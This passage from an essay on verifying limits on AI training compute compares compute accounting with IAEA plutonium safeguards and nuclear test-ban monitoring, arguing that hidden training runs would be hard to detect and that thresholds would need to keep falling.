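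Computation is more like plutonium in solution, and it has the same problem of scale. In 90 days at a utilization of 0.4, OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents could perform about 1.1×10²⁸ FLOP. A hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be less than 1% of that. To catch it with 5% error rates, an auditor would need accounts whose error had a standard deviation of about 0.28% of the total. The agency expects 0.3% at plants that make uranium fuel, so this accuracy is plausible, but nobody has shown that an auditor can achieve it for compute.

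Accounting for every chip-hour would not be enough either. Missing plutonium leaves a gap between what went in and what remains. But a company's chip-hours can add up even if its records describe an illegal training run as customer service, and once the run is over, there is no leftover material to weigh.

Compute also has no stable equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity" of nuclear material. The agency's 2001 and 2022 glossaries both give 8 kg for plutonium, but regulators would have to keep lowering their figure for the smallest training run of concern as methods improved.

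For nuclear tests, the Office of Technology Assessment suggested starting with a limit that existing methods could monitor well, about 10 kilotons, while building a network able to monitor 1 or 2 kilotons. The two countries would then lower the limit as they gained experience. Regulators could lower a compute limit in the same way, but they would have less time than the seismologists did, because the capability available below the limit would keep growing while inspectors learned to monitor it.
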